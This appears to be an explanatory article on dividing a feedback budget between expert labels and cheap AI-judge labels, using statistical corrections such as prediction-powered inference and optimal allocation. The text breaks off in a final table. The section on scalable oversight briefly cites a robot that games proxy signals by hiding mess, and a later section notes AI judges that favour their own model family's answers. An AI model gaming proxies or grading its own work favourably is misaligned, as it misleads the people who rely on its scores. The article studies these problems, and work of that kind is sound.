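# Dividing a Feedback Budget Between Cheap Judgments and Expert Labels

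## What is the problem of dividing a feedback budget?

People who build AI systems need judgments of the systems' outputs, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a summary is faithful, or which of two replies is better. Expert judgments are expensive. Judgments from crowdworkers, automatic checks and other AI models cost far less but contain more mistakes. Dividing a feedback budget means deciding how much to spend on each kind of judgment and which items to send to experts. The decision is hard because the errors in cheap judgments often lean in one direction. Buying more of these judgments averages out random errors, which makes the result more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias.

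An invented example puts numbers on this. A company has a model that answers patients' medical questions, and it wants to know what share of the answers physicians would accept. A physician charges $20 to read one answer and accept or reject it. A second language model gives the same kind of verdict for $0.20. The company has $5,000 to spend. Physicians would accept 70% of all the answers if they could read every one, and the second model would accept 76%. The two disagree on 10% of answers, and the disagreement is lopsided:

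| | Second model accepts | Second model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician accepts | 68% | 2% | 70% |
| Physician rejects | 8% | 22% | 30% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

The company knows none of these percentages in advance.

The physician's verdict is the *expert label*, written H. It is expensive and serves as the target. Physicians can also be wrong, but for now we treat their verdict as the truth. The second model is an *AI judge*, a language model that produces *proxy labels*, written G, which are cheap judgments of the same items that may be systematically wrong. Both labels are 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", so the average of a batch of labels is an acceptance rate. The *cost ratio*, c_g/c_h, is the price of a proxy label divided by the price of an expert label. Here it is 0.20/20 = 0.01, so one physician label costs as much as a hundred judge labels.

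### Bias and variance

Suppose the company buys only judge labels, 2,000 of them for $400, and finds an acceptance rate near 76%. Another random sample of 2,000 answers would give a slightly different estimate, and the *variance* measures how much the estimate spreads across such samples. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance of the average is the acceptance rate times the rejection rate, divided by the number of labels, which here is 0.76 × 0.24 / 2,000, or about 0.00009. Its square root, the standard error, is just under one percentage point. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so the company would report a range of about 74% to 78%, well above the true rate of 70%.

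More judge labels make this worse in one respect, because they narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the company spends the whole $5,000 on the judge, it gets 25,000 labels and an interval of roughly 75.5% to 76.5%. The remaining error is *bias*, the part of an estimate's error that does not shrink as more labels of the same kind come in. Here it is 6 points, the 8% of wrong acceptances minus the 2% of wrong rejections.

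A judge's bias is the difference between the rate at which it wrongly accepts answers and the rate at which it wrongly rejects them. A judge that wrongly accepted 5% of answers and wrongly rejected another 5% would disagree with physicians exactly as often as this one does, but its average would be correct. An accuracy figure such as "90% agreement with physicians" is therefore not enough to determine the bias.

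Physician labels have the opposite weakness. The same $5,000 buys only 250 of them. Their average has no bias, but its standard error is the square root of 0.70 × 0.30 / 250, which is 2.9 points, and a typical interval runs from 64% to 76%. To compare the two kinds of error on one scale, statisticians use the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It equals the bias squared plus the variance. Its square root is in percentage points again:

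| Purchase | Cost | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 judge labels | $400 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 74% to 78% |
| 25,000 judge labels | $5,000 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 75.5% to 76.5% |
| 250 physician labels | $5,000 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 64% to 76% |

Suppose the company has promised to release the model only if physicians would accept at least 75% of its answers. With 25,000 judge labels, it would be very confident that the model met this standard and would release it by mistake. With 250 physician labels, it usually couldn't rule out a 75% acceptance rate, so it still wouldn't know whether to release the model.

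Physician labels give a lower mean squared error than judge labels only when the budget is above about $1,160. A budget of $400 buys 20 physician labels, whose standard error of about 10 points is larger than the judge's steady 6-point bias. With 59 or more physician labels, the error is lower than with any number of judge labels. But the company can't work out which side of the break-even point it is on without knowing the bias, which it can't estimate from judge labels alone. It needs at least some answers rated by both a physician and the judge. It can then estimate the bias and subtract it, so it makes sense to buy both kinds of label together.

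### How biased real judges are

The invented judge is a good one, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75. Kappa is a common measure of agreement between two raters that discounts the matches they would reach by chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine AI judges rate answers to 3,800 German medical questions. The best AI judge reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, close to the physicians' own 0.709.

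Close agreement did not rule out systematic bias. Five of the nine judges had also written some of the answers, and four of those five rated their own answers more favorably than judges from other model families did. Such bias cancels out in a comparison of two models only if the judge favors both equally.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted a set of health consultations to Japanese medicine and checked nine AI judge configurations against 997 physician-reviewed judgments. All nine were stricter than the physicians, the reverse of the invented example. On case scores with a maximum of 1, the average shortfall ranged from 0.046 for the mildest judge to 0.219 for the harshest. Three of the judges had almost the same balanced F1 scores (another agreement measure, where 1 is perfect) of 0.846, 0.850 and 0.851, but their biases were −0.141, −0.087 and −0.046. Such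 small differences in agreement would have given a buyer little basis for choosing the least biased of the three.

### What labels cost

Twenty dollars buys twelve minutes of a clinician's time at $100 an hour, the rate behind the cost figures in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026). That seems enough to read one answer and give a verdict, but not to write the grading criteria for a single case, which took the clinicians in that study almost 18 minutes and cost about $29.50. Hisada and colleagues paid their physicians about 860,000 yen for a planned 80 hours or so, close to 11,000 yen an hour. Experts in other professions can cost more. PYMNTS, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, and specialists in condensed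 matter physics $170.

The $0.20 for a judge label is fairly high. The commercial judges that Hisada and colleagues tested cost between $0.0008 and $0.006 per criterion, and a case had about 13 criteria, so grading a whole answer cost between one and eight cents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, 4,740 judgments by the older model GPT-4o cost $30.98, well under a cent each. The price depends heavily on the model and the amount of text it processes. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, assuming about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each, and at most $0.0025 for a model run on researchers' own machines. A cost ratio of 0.01 is therefore cautious. For many medical evaluations, 0.001 would be closer, which would make the judge look like an even better bargain but would not change its bias.

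The cost gap is narrower when the human raters are not experts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labeling TikTok comments for hate speech cost $0.083 a label with crowdworkers and $0.001 with GPT-5.2. An earlier paper, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), reported a smaller gap, with a preference between two summaries costing $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from an AI.

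### Where the question comes from

In AI safety, the question goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which listed it under the name "scalable oversight". The paper's example is a robot that cleans an office. Its owners want a high rating from a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has time for such an inspection after every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to collect, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals "don't perfectly track what we care about", and a robot that sweeps the mess under a rug does well on them. Amodei and colleagues suggested using the true objective a limited number of times and an imperfect proxy often.

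They also gave the idea a more exact form, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system sees a reward for each attempt. Here it sees the reward for only a small fraction of its attempts but is judged on all of them. It may see rewards for a random subset, or request them where they would help it learn most. Part of the task is to find proxies that predict the reward and to learn when each one is valid.

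Much later work on oversight focused on a different worry, that a very capable AI might do things no human could evaluate at all. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather than Qualitative Problem*, argued that this had drawn attention away from the more central case, in which people could understand any single action given enough time, but the AI takes too many actions for them to spend long on each. A developer must then set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem the reviewers will catch. On this view, a better oversight technique achieves the same quality of judgment with less human time.

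Shlegeris acknowledged a limit to this framing. Some actions might be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the entire AI project, which would make checking it impossible in practice. He thought this implausible for early transformative systems not much smarter than people, and he expected much of the risk to come from those systems. He also distinguished two ways that oversight can fall short at a given quality. Reviewers may produce too few labels for the money, or they may produce them too late, which delays agents waiting for approval and makes it harder to train a model while it is running. The medical example involves only the first problem.

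### Measuring a model and training one

The company in the example wants to evaluate its model. If it also used the same labels to train the model, the best way to divide the money would change.

The goal of measurement is to estimate a single number, the average expert label over all answers. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) states the problem as minimizing the mean squared error of that estimate while keeping total spending within a budget. In the paper's setting, the expert can be a person or a larger AI model checking a smaller one, and the budget can be measured in computing time instead of dollars. If the company sends a fixed share of answers to physicians, chosen at random, the best share depends on the cost ratio and on how large the judge's errors are compared with the natural variation in the expert labels. It doesn't depend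 on the size of the budget, so a company with twice the money should buy twice as many of both labels.

The goal of training is a model that behaves well rather than a single number, and here the size of the budget does affect the best mix of labels. The developer either adjusts the model directly on labeled examples or first trains a *reward model* on people's preferences and then uses its scores as the training signal. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained language models on text classification tasks, with accurate labels priced at ten times the cost of weak ones. Buying only weak labels worked best at small budgets, a mixture worked best at intermediate budgets, and only accurate labels worked best at large budgets. Weak labels were right often enough to improve the model, but their benefit shrank as training on them approached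 convergence, after which additional money was better spent on accurate labels.

Bias also affects measurement and training differently. A judge that scores every answer 0.06 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 would make a measurement of the average wrong, but it would not harm a model that learns from comparisons between answers, because the better answer still gets the higher score. Another judge might be accurate except that it overrates confident answers that leave out a dosage warning. If such answers are rare, the measured average hardly changes. But training makes a model produce more of whatever earns a high score, so these answers may become more common.

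Cheap labels can be good enough for training. When Lee and colleagues trained one summarization model on AI preferences and another on human preferences, human evaluators liked the two equally well. But the human labels came from non-specialists comparing summaries of Reddit posts, so the result is weak evidence about medical answers, where a person may need years of training to see that one of two replies is dangerous.

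## How can a few expert labels correct many cheap ones?

The standard answer comes from survey statistics. In 1938 Jerzy Neyman published a theory of *double sampling*, also called two-phase or two-stage sampling, for surveys where measuring the quantity of interest takes a long, expensive interview but a related quantity is cheap to record. The surveyor records the cheap quantity for a large sample and interviews only a subsample. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*, a thesis on the history of the field, calls this Neyman's last contribution to survey sampling.

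In 1970 the statistician Aaron Tenenbein analyzed yes-or-no labels from two devices, an expensive one that always classifies correctly and a cheap one that sometimes makes mistakes. *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (Swensen, 1988) applied this scheme to Norwegian labor statistics. Government registers recorded whether each person belonged to the labor force, but late updates and mismatched definitions caused errors. Quarterly interviews were more accurate but covered only a sample.

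The company with the medical model can do the same thing. Suppose the AI judge rates N = 2,000 answers and accepts 1,520 of them, or 76%. The company then picks n = 200 of these answers at random and has physicians read them:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician accepts | 143 | 3 | 146 |
| Physician rejects | 17 | 37 | 54 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The physicians accepted 146 of the 200 answers, or 73%, which is 3 points above the true rate of 70%. The table shows that the judge accepted 80% of these 200 answers but only 76% of all 2,000, so the physicians probably saw slightly better answers than average.

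Tenenbein's estimate corrects for this by using a separate physician acceptance rate for each of the judge's two verdicts. Physicians accepted 143 of the 160 answers the judge accepted (89.4%) and 3 of the 40 it rejected (7.5%). Among all 2,000 answers, the judge accepted 76% and rejected 24%, so the estimate is 0.76 × 89.4% + 0.24 × 7.5% = 69.7%.

### The difference estimator

A simpler correction works for any kind of score, not only for yes-or-no labels. It starts from the judge's average and adds the average gap between the physicians and the judge:

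estimate = (average of G over all N items) + (average of H − G over the n items that experts labeled)

In the sample above, the judge wrongly accepted 17 answers and wrongly rejected 3, so H − G averages (3 − 17)/200, or −7 points. The estimate is 76% − 7 points = 69%.

This estimator is unbiased, however bad the judge is. Over repeated samples, the first part averages to the judge's true acceptance rate, E[G]. Because the company picks the 200 answers at random, the second part averages to the true gap, E[H] − E[G]. The sum is E[H], the physicians' rate. For example, if the judge accepted every answer, G would always be 1, and the estimate would be 1 plus the average of H − 1, which equals the physicians' average on those 200 answers.

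A bad judge does affect the variance. To see how, rewrite the estimate in terms of a number the company doesn't know, the average verdict that physicians would give if they read all N answers:

estimate = (average of H over all N) + (average of H − G over the n) − (average of H − G over all N)

The first term varies only because the 2,000 answers are themselves a sample, and its variance is Var(H)/N. The other two terms together are the error from measuring the gap on 200 answers instead of 2,000. For any given set of 2,000 answers, this error averages to zero over the possible choices of 200, so it is uncorrelated with the first term and the variances add:

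variance = Var(H)/N + (1/n − 1/N) × Var(H − G)

If physicians read everything, n equals N and the second term vanishes.

In the example, Var(H) is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The gap H − G is −1 for 8% of answers, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, less than half as large. Fewer physician labels are needed because they are used only to estimate the judge's error, which varies less from answer to answer than the physicians' verdicts do. The total variance is 0.21/2,000 + (1/200 − 1/2,000) × 0.0964, or about 0.00054, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 from the 200 physician labels alone.

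The labels cost $4,400, of which $400 goes to the judge. Spending all of it on physicians would buy 220 labels and a standard error of 3.1 points. With the combined estimate, a typical 95% interval runs from about 65.5% to 74.5%, just below the 75% acceptance rate that the company promised. (Whether 200 is the best number of physician labels is a separate calculation, which depends on the cost ratio.)

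### Prediction-powered inference

Machine learning researchers now call this method *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, a name from *Prediction-Powered Inference* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023). They consider a scientist who has a few gold-standard measurements and many predictions from a machine learning system. They note that for an average, their estimator is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling. They added a general recipe that applies the same kind of correction to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how the prediction system works.

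In their basic setup, unlike in the calculation above, the unlabeled items form a separate sample, so the variance is Var(G)/N + Var(H − G)/n, where N counts only the unlabeled items. If the company averaged the judge's verdicts over just the 1,800 answers that no physician read, its standard error would be 2.4 points instead of 2.3.

### Power tuning

Plain PPI can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Suppose the judge tossed a coin for each answer. Its verdicts would have a variance of 0.25 and would be uncorrelated with the physicians', so Var(H − G) would be 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46. The standard error would rise to 4.7 points, against 3.2 for the physician labels alone. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the company would have spent $400 on verdicts that made it less precise.

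Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem with a weight λ on the cheap labels, which they choose to minimize the variance. They call this *power tuning*. For an average, the estimate becomes

estimate = (average of H over the n) + λ × (average of G over all N − average of G over the n)

With λ = 0 this is the physicians' average, and with λ = 1 it is the difference estimator. In the sample above, the physicians' average is 73%, and the judge's average is 4 points lower on the full set than on the 200 that the physicians labeled. Plain PPI subtracts all 4 points from the physicians' average, while power tuning subtracts a fraction of them that depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the physicians'.

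The best fraction follows from the variance formula, with λG in place of G. The only part that depends on λ is

Var(H − λG) = Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, G) + λ² Var(G)

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at λ = Cov(H, G)/Var(G). In the example, the covariance is 0.68 − 0.70 × 0.76 = 0.148 and the variance of G is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824, so the best λ is about 0.81. With yes-or-no labels, the best λ is the share of judge-accepted answers that physicians accept minus the share of judge-rejected answers that they accept, which here is 89% − 8%.

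In *PPI++*, the cheap average covers only the unlabeled items, which adds a factor of 1 + r to the formula. The best λ becomes Cov(H, G)/((1 + r) Var(G)), where r is the number of labeled items divided by the number of unlabeled ones. With 200 labeled and 1,800 unlabeled answers, the best λ is 0.73, and it approaches 0.81 as the number of unlabeled answers grows. Both versions give the same estimate when each uses its own best λ.

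At the best λ, Var(H − λG) equals Var(H) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the physicians'. This can never exceed Var(H), so in principle the judge's labels can't make the estimate less precise. If the judge labels at random, the covariance and λ are both zero, and the estimate is just the physicians' average. A judge that gets most verdicts backwards still helps, because λ is then negative. The plain difference estimator, by contrast, is more precise than the physicians' average only when the best λ is above one half.

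Tuning hardly matters for the company's fairly good judge, lowering the standard error only from 2.32 points to 2.26. It matters more for mediocre judges. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated true scores with a variance of 1 and predictions that equaled the true score plus random noise. When the noise also had a variance of 1, the tuned method clearly beat both plain PPI and the labeled data alone. Plain PPI gained nothing because the prediction errors varied as much as the scores themselves, while a λ of about one half removed close to half of the variance. When predictions were very accurate, as with a classifier that picks out spiral galaxies in more than 1.3 million images, tuned and plain PPI performed almost identically.

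The company has to estimate λ, usually from the same 200 answers. The corrected estimate is then no longer exactly unbiased, and the guarantee that tuning never hurts holds only for large samples. In the simulations, the tuned method was "essentially never worse" than either alternative. With a few dozen expert labels, though, fixing λ in advance from an earlier batch would be safer.

For yes-or-no labels, power tuning can exactly reproduce Tenenbein's 1970 estimate. If the company estimates λ from its 200 answers as the difference between 89.4% and 7.5%, it gets 73% − 0.819 × 4 points = 69.7%, the same as Tenenbein's method. The variances also agree. Swensen gives Tenenbein's large-sample variance as the variance of H times [(1 − K)/n + K/N], where K is the squared correlation between the two classifications. With K = 0.57, the standard error is again 2.26 points.

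### When some items are likelier to reach an expert

So far every answer has had the same chance of going to a physician. The company might want to check answers about drug doses more often than answers about sunscreen. If it sent half the dose answers to physicians and one in twenty of the others, a simple average of H − G would give the dose answers too much weight.

The remedy is *inverse-probability weighting*. Let π(x) be the probability that item x goes to an expert. This rule is the *annotation policy*. Each expert label counts 1/π(x) times, so a dose answer counts twice and any other answer twenty times, since it stands in for nineteen similar answers that no physician read. Applied to the gap between expert and judge, the weighting gives

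estimate = average over all N items of [ G + (ξ/π(x)) × (H − G) ]

where ξ is 1 if an expert labeled the item and 0 otherwise. For any particular answer, ξ/π(x) averages to 1 over repeated draws, so the bracket averages to G + (H − G) = H. Once again the judge's quality plays no part in the argument.

Statisticians call this estimator *doubly robust*. In the version for general missing-data problems, G is a prediction of H, and the estimate is valid in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Usually an analyst has to guess at both. For example, a hospital reviewing which of its records happened to receive a second opinion doesn't know how likely each record was to get one. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that an evaluator who assigns the expert reviews sets the probabilities and therefore knows them, so the estimate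 stays valid even if the judge is wrong in unforeseen ways. This is a strong argument for choosing the expert sample at random with recorded probabilities, because the company can then rely on its own procedure instead of assumptions about an AI model's behavior.

If the company draws each item independently, the variance is

variance = (1/N) × { Var(H) + average of [ (1/π(x) − 1) × u(x) ] }

where u(x) is the *conditional error*, the expected squared difference between H and G on items like x. In the example, with a 10% chance for every answer, u averages 0.10 and the standard error is 2.4 points. Weighting the physician labels in the same way but leaving out the judge would give 5.7, partly because the number of labels now varies from draw to draw.

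A single probability close to zero in this formula can produce a huge variance, as Liu and Wang (2019) noted in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*. They used the same kind of estimator to estimate how a whole pool of crowdworkers would vote on an item when only some of them had labeled it. Suppose the company gave some answers a 1-in-1,000 chance of review. If one of these were reviewed and the physician disagreed with the judge, it would count 1,000 times in an average over 2,000 answers and move the estimate by 50 percentage points. A common fix is to cap the weights, but Liu and Wang showed that this brings back some bias, all of it from the cases whose weights hit the cap. It is simpler to avoid setting such small probabilities. Choosing good ones requires deciding which items experts should see.

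### Correcting from the judge's error rates

An older approach from epidemiology treats the judge like a medical test. Rogan and Gladen (1978) wanted to know how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. Their correction needs the test's sensitivity q₁ (here, the share of physician-accepted answers that the judge accepts) and its specificity q₀ (the share of physician-rejected answers that the judge rejects). If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, then

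estimate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, q₁ is 68/70 = 0.971 and q₀ is 22/30 = 0.733, so the estimate is (0.76 + 0.733 − 1)/0.705 = 70%, the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) contrasts it with PPI, which does not model the judge's reliability.

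The formula needs the true error rates, and a company has to estimate them from a limited number of expert labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches for the case in which those labels come from a random sample of the same items. They proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, plain PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Optimally tuned PPI has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach without further assumptions. Their formulas give these standard errors for the medical example, with 200 labeled and 1,800 unlabeled answers:

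| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 200 physician labels alone | 3.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.1 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 2.4 |
| PPI with the best λ | 2.3 |

Even with a good judge, Rogan–Gladen barely improves on the physician labels alone. It uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence from the share of the random sample that physicians accepted. It also divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which magnifies every error in the numerator. For the medical judge the divisor is 0.705, which is tolerable. For a judge that is right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, it is 0.2, which multiplies each error by five.

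Chen and colleagues saw this in simulations with 2,000 items, 20 to 200 expert labels and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. With the 60% judges, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. The tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. In another simulation, the judge gave ratings of 1, 2 or 3 that didn't rise in proportion to the true scores. All the corrected intervals stayed valid, but a single λ fits a straight line, and the narrowest intervals came from estimating the average true score separately for each rating.

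They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. The older GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and the methods used a random 10% of the human votes. In some cases, 90% intervals based on the judge alone missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. Tuned PPI's intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for plain PPI.

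That is good evidence that the correction removes bias, but not that it saves expert labels, because the test did not compare it with using the human votes alone. By a rough calculation, the 41 to 49 votes available to each method would give a 90% interval at most 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the tuned intervals. These judges were weak, with q₀ + q₁ − 1 between 0.14 and 0.46, so even an ideal method could have gained little from them. How many expert labels a judge can save depends on how well its judgments correlate with the experts'.

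Rogan–Gladen has one advantage when the expert labels come from somewhere else. Suppose an update makes the company's model worse, and physicians would now accept only 40% of its answers. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it will accept about 55%. Subtracting the old 6-point gap would give 49%, which is 9 points too high, whereas Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates would give 40%. The gap depends on the share of good answers, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when that share changes.

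The correction then works only if the error rates stay the same, which is often doubtful. In the Chatbot Arena test, GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it was Qwen3-235B, although each figure comes from only a few dozen votes. Judges that favor their own model family's answers would also have different error rates for different models. The assumption is easier to defend within a single project, but it should still be stated. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used Rogan–Gladen to estimate how often pairs drawn from different peer reviewers were similar. On a labeled set, the AI classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied those rates to 65,704 pairs and noted as a limitation that the rates might vary across the whole set.

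A company that can label a random sample of the answers it cares about should therefore use tuned PPI. The lay summary of the conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* makes a slightly weaker claim than the theorem, that the PPI approach is "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of human labels.

### What the correction assumes

PPI requires no assumptions about the judge but several about the expert labels. The company must choose the items for expert review at random, with known probabilities above zero for every item. Many teams break this rule by sending people only the outputs that an automatic check has flagged. If physicians read only the answers that the judge rejected, they would overturn about 8% of those verdicts and never see an answer it wrongly accepted. The measured gap would be +8 points instead of −6, and the "corrected"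 estimate would be 84%, further from the truth than the judge's 76%. Reweighting can't fix this, because the accepted answers had no chance of review.

The labeled and unlabeled items must also come from the same population. A gap measured on English questions in March may not hold for Spanish questions in June, even with the same judge and physicians. It is safest to draw a fresh expert sample whenever the model, the judge or the mix of questions changes.

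The judge must not have learned from the same expert labels that the company uses to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this makes the prediction errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. The judge can learn from the labels even without formal training. If an engineer rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the physicians on those 200 answers, the remaining gap between the judge and the physicians will understate the judge's errors on the other 1,800.

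Finally, the method estimates the average expert label, even if the experts are wrong. If the physicians approve answers too readily when they are tired, the corrected estimate will be too high by the same amount as their average label. Collecting more of their verdicts will make the company more confident in the estimate without reducing that error.

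## How many expert labels should a fixed budget buy?

The company's $5,000 could pay for 240 physician labels and 1,000 judge labels, or for 150 physician labels and 10,000 judge labels. If the company corrects the judge's average as described above, the standard error is 2.3 points with the first mixture and 2.6 with the second, compared with 2.9 for physician labels alone. In their 2025 work on cost-optimal evaluation, Angelopoulos and colleagues derived the mixture that gives the lowest error.

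### The square-root rule

Suppose the judge rates every answer, and each answer has the same probability p of also going to a physician. An answer then costs c_g + p·c_h on average, so a budget B covers N = B/(c_g + p·c_h) answers. Write D for E(H − G)², the average squared difference between the two labels. For yes-or-no labels, D is simply the rate of disagreement. With the same p for every answer, the earlier variance formula for weighted labels simplifies to

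variance = (1/N) × [Var(H) − D + D/p]

Putting in the value of N gives

B × variance = (c_g + p·c_h) × [Var(H) − D + D/p]

Sending more answers to physicians raises the cost of each answer but lowers the variance that each one contributes. Multiplied out, the right-hand side has two terms that depend on p: p·c_h·(Var(H) − D), which grows with p, and c_g·D/p, which shrinks. The product of these two terms is the same for every p, so their sum is smallest where they are equal. This happens at

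p = √[ (c_g/c_h) × D / (Var(H) − D) ]

In the medical example, D is 0.10 and Var(H) is 0.21, so the best rate is √(0.01 × 0.10/0.11), or about 9.5%. Each answer costs $2.11 on average, and the budget covers about 2,370 answers, of which 226 go to physicians. The standard error is 2.2 points. Physicians working alone would need 430 labels, costing $8,600, to match it, so the design has an *effective sample size* of 430.

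About 90% of the money still goes to physicians. A physician label costs a hundred times as much as a judge label, but because of the square root, the company buys about a tenth as many physician labels as judge labels, so it spends roughly ten times as much on physicians. Splitting the money evenly would buy 125 physician labels and 12,500 judge labels, and the standard error would be 2.8 points, hardly better than with physicians alone.

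*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) turns the rule into a check on a completed study. The share of the variance that comes from having few expert labels should equal the share of the budget spent on them. In one of the paper's experiments, a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5, about 16 times as expensive, served as the expert on 50 of them. Having few expert labels caused about 90% of the variance, but those labels made up only about 44% of the cost. The best design would have sent about 17% of the prompts to the expert instead of 5%.

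### The same rule in survey sampling

Survey statisticians have long used a version of this rule with the correlation in place of D. If the company uses power tuning, the variance is Var(H) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N], and the best rate becomes

p = √[ (c_g/c_h) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ² ]

*Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation* (Ahmed and Bonham, 1982) applied the classical theory to rangeland in Colorado. Field workers could clip and weigh all the plants on a plot for $5, or estimate the weight by eye for $0.50. For plants of the genus *Chenopodium*, the estimates by eye explained about 82% of the variation in the true weights. The rule gives √(0.1 × 0.18/0.82), or about 0.15, which means clipping one plot for every seven estimated. The survey had to reach a set precision for several kinds of plant at once, and *Chenopodium* had the hardest target to meet. The final plan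 was 99 clipped plots and about 670 estimated by eye, the ratio that *Chenopodium* alone would have required. A company whose physicians grade both accuracy and tone could likewise plan around whichever target is harder to meet.

In *Three-Phase Sampling for Numerical and for Binary Data*, Erdem (1987) found that the rule has the same form for yes-or-no labels as for measurements. The medical judge has a ρ² of 0.57, so with power tuning the best rate is 8.7%. The company would buy 224 physician labels and about 2,590 judge labels, giving a standard error of 2.1 points.

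The rule also carries over to narrower questions, such as how often physicians accept answers to 70-year-old patients. Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, estimate an average for one kind of case by giving more weight to items that resemble it. Their best ratio of labeled to unlabeled items is

n/N = √[ (c_u/c_l) × σ²(H − G)/σ²(G) ]

where c_u and c_l are the prices of an unlabeled and a labeled item, and the two σ² terms are the variances of the weighted gap and the weighted prediction. These variances depend on the case in question, so the best split for 70-year-olds may differ from the best split for 30-year-olds. With equal weights on all items, the formula gives the company about 220 physician labels and 3,000 judge labels. It needs more judge labels than before because in this setup the unlabeled items form a separate sample.

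Social scientists face the same choice when they use language models to predict how people will behave in an experiment. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human subjects as the gold standard and the model's predictions as additional, possibly informative data. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *mixedsubjects*, provide software that computes how to divide a budget between human subjects and model predictions.

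### When the judge is not worth buying

If the judge disagrees with physicians too often, the formula for p gives a value above 1, so physicians should read every answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this happens once D reaches Var(H) × c_h/(c_h + c_g). At a cost ratio of 0.01, the threshold is 99% of Var(H), which corresponds to a disagreement rate of 20.8%.

This threshold is a little too generous to the judge. The proof assumes that the company pays for a judge label on every answer even when physicians read all of them, whereas a company that drops the judge also saves its fee. At the best rate, the mixture has a variance of [√(c_h·D) + √(c_g·(Var(H) − D))]²/B, while physicians alone give c_h·Var(H)/B. Comparing the two shows that the judge is worth buying only if

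√(D/Var(H)) < (c_h − c_g)/(c_h + c_g)

For a $0.20 judge, the highest acceptable disagreement rate is then 20.2%, almost the same as before. For a $2 judge, it is 14.1% instead of 19.1%.

Power tuning makes it easier for a judge to be worth its price, because some of its errors no longer matter. The correlation ρ now has to satisfy ρ² > 4k/(1 + k)², where k is the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 0.01, a correlation just above 0.2 is enough. At 0.1, which is closer to the cost ratio between AI judges and crowdworkers in some of the studies above, the correlation must exceed 0.57.

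### A cheaper judge or a better one

The company might be able to choose between a cheap model and a more accurate one. This table gives the standard error, in percentage points, that the square-root rule achieves with $5,000 and no power tuning:

| Price of a judge label | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| $0.20 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
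| $2.00 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

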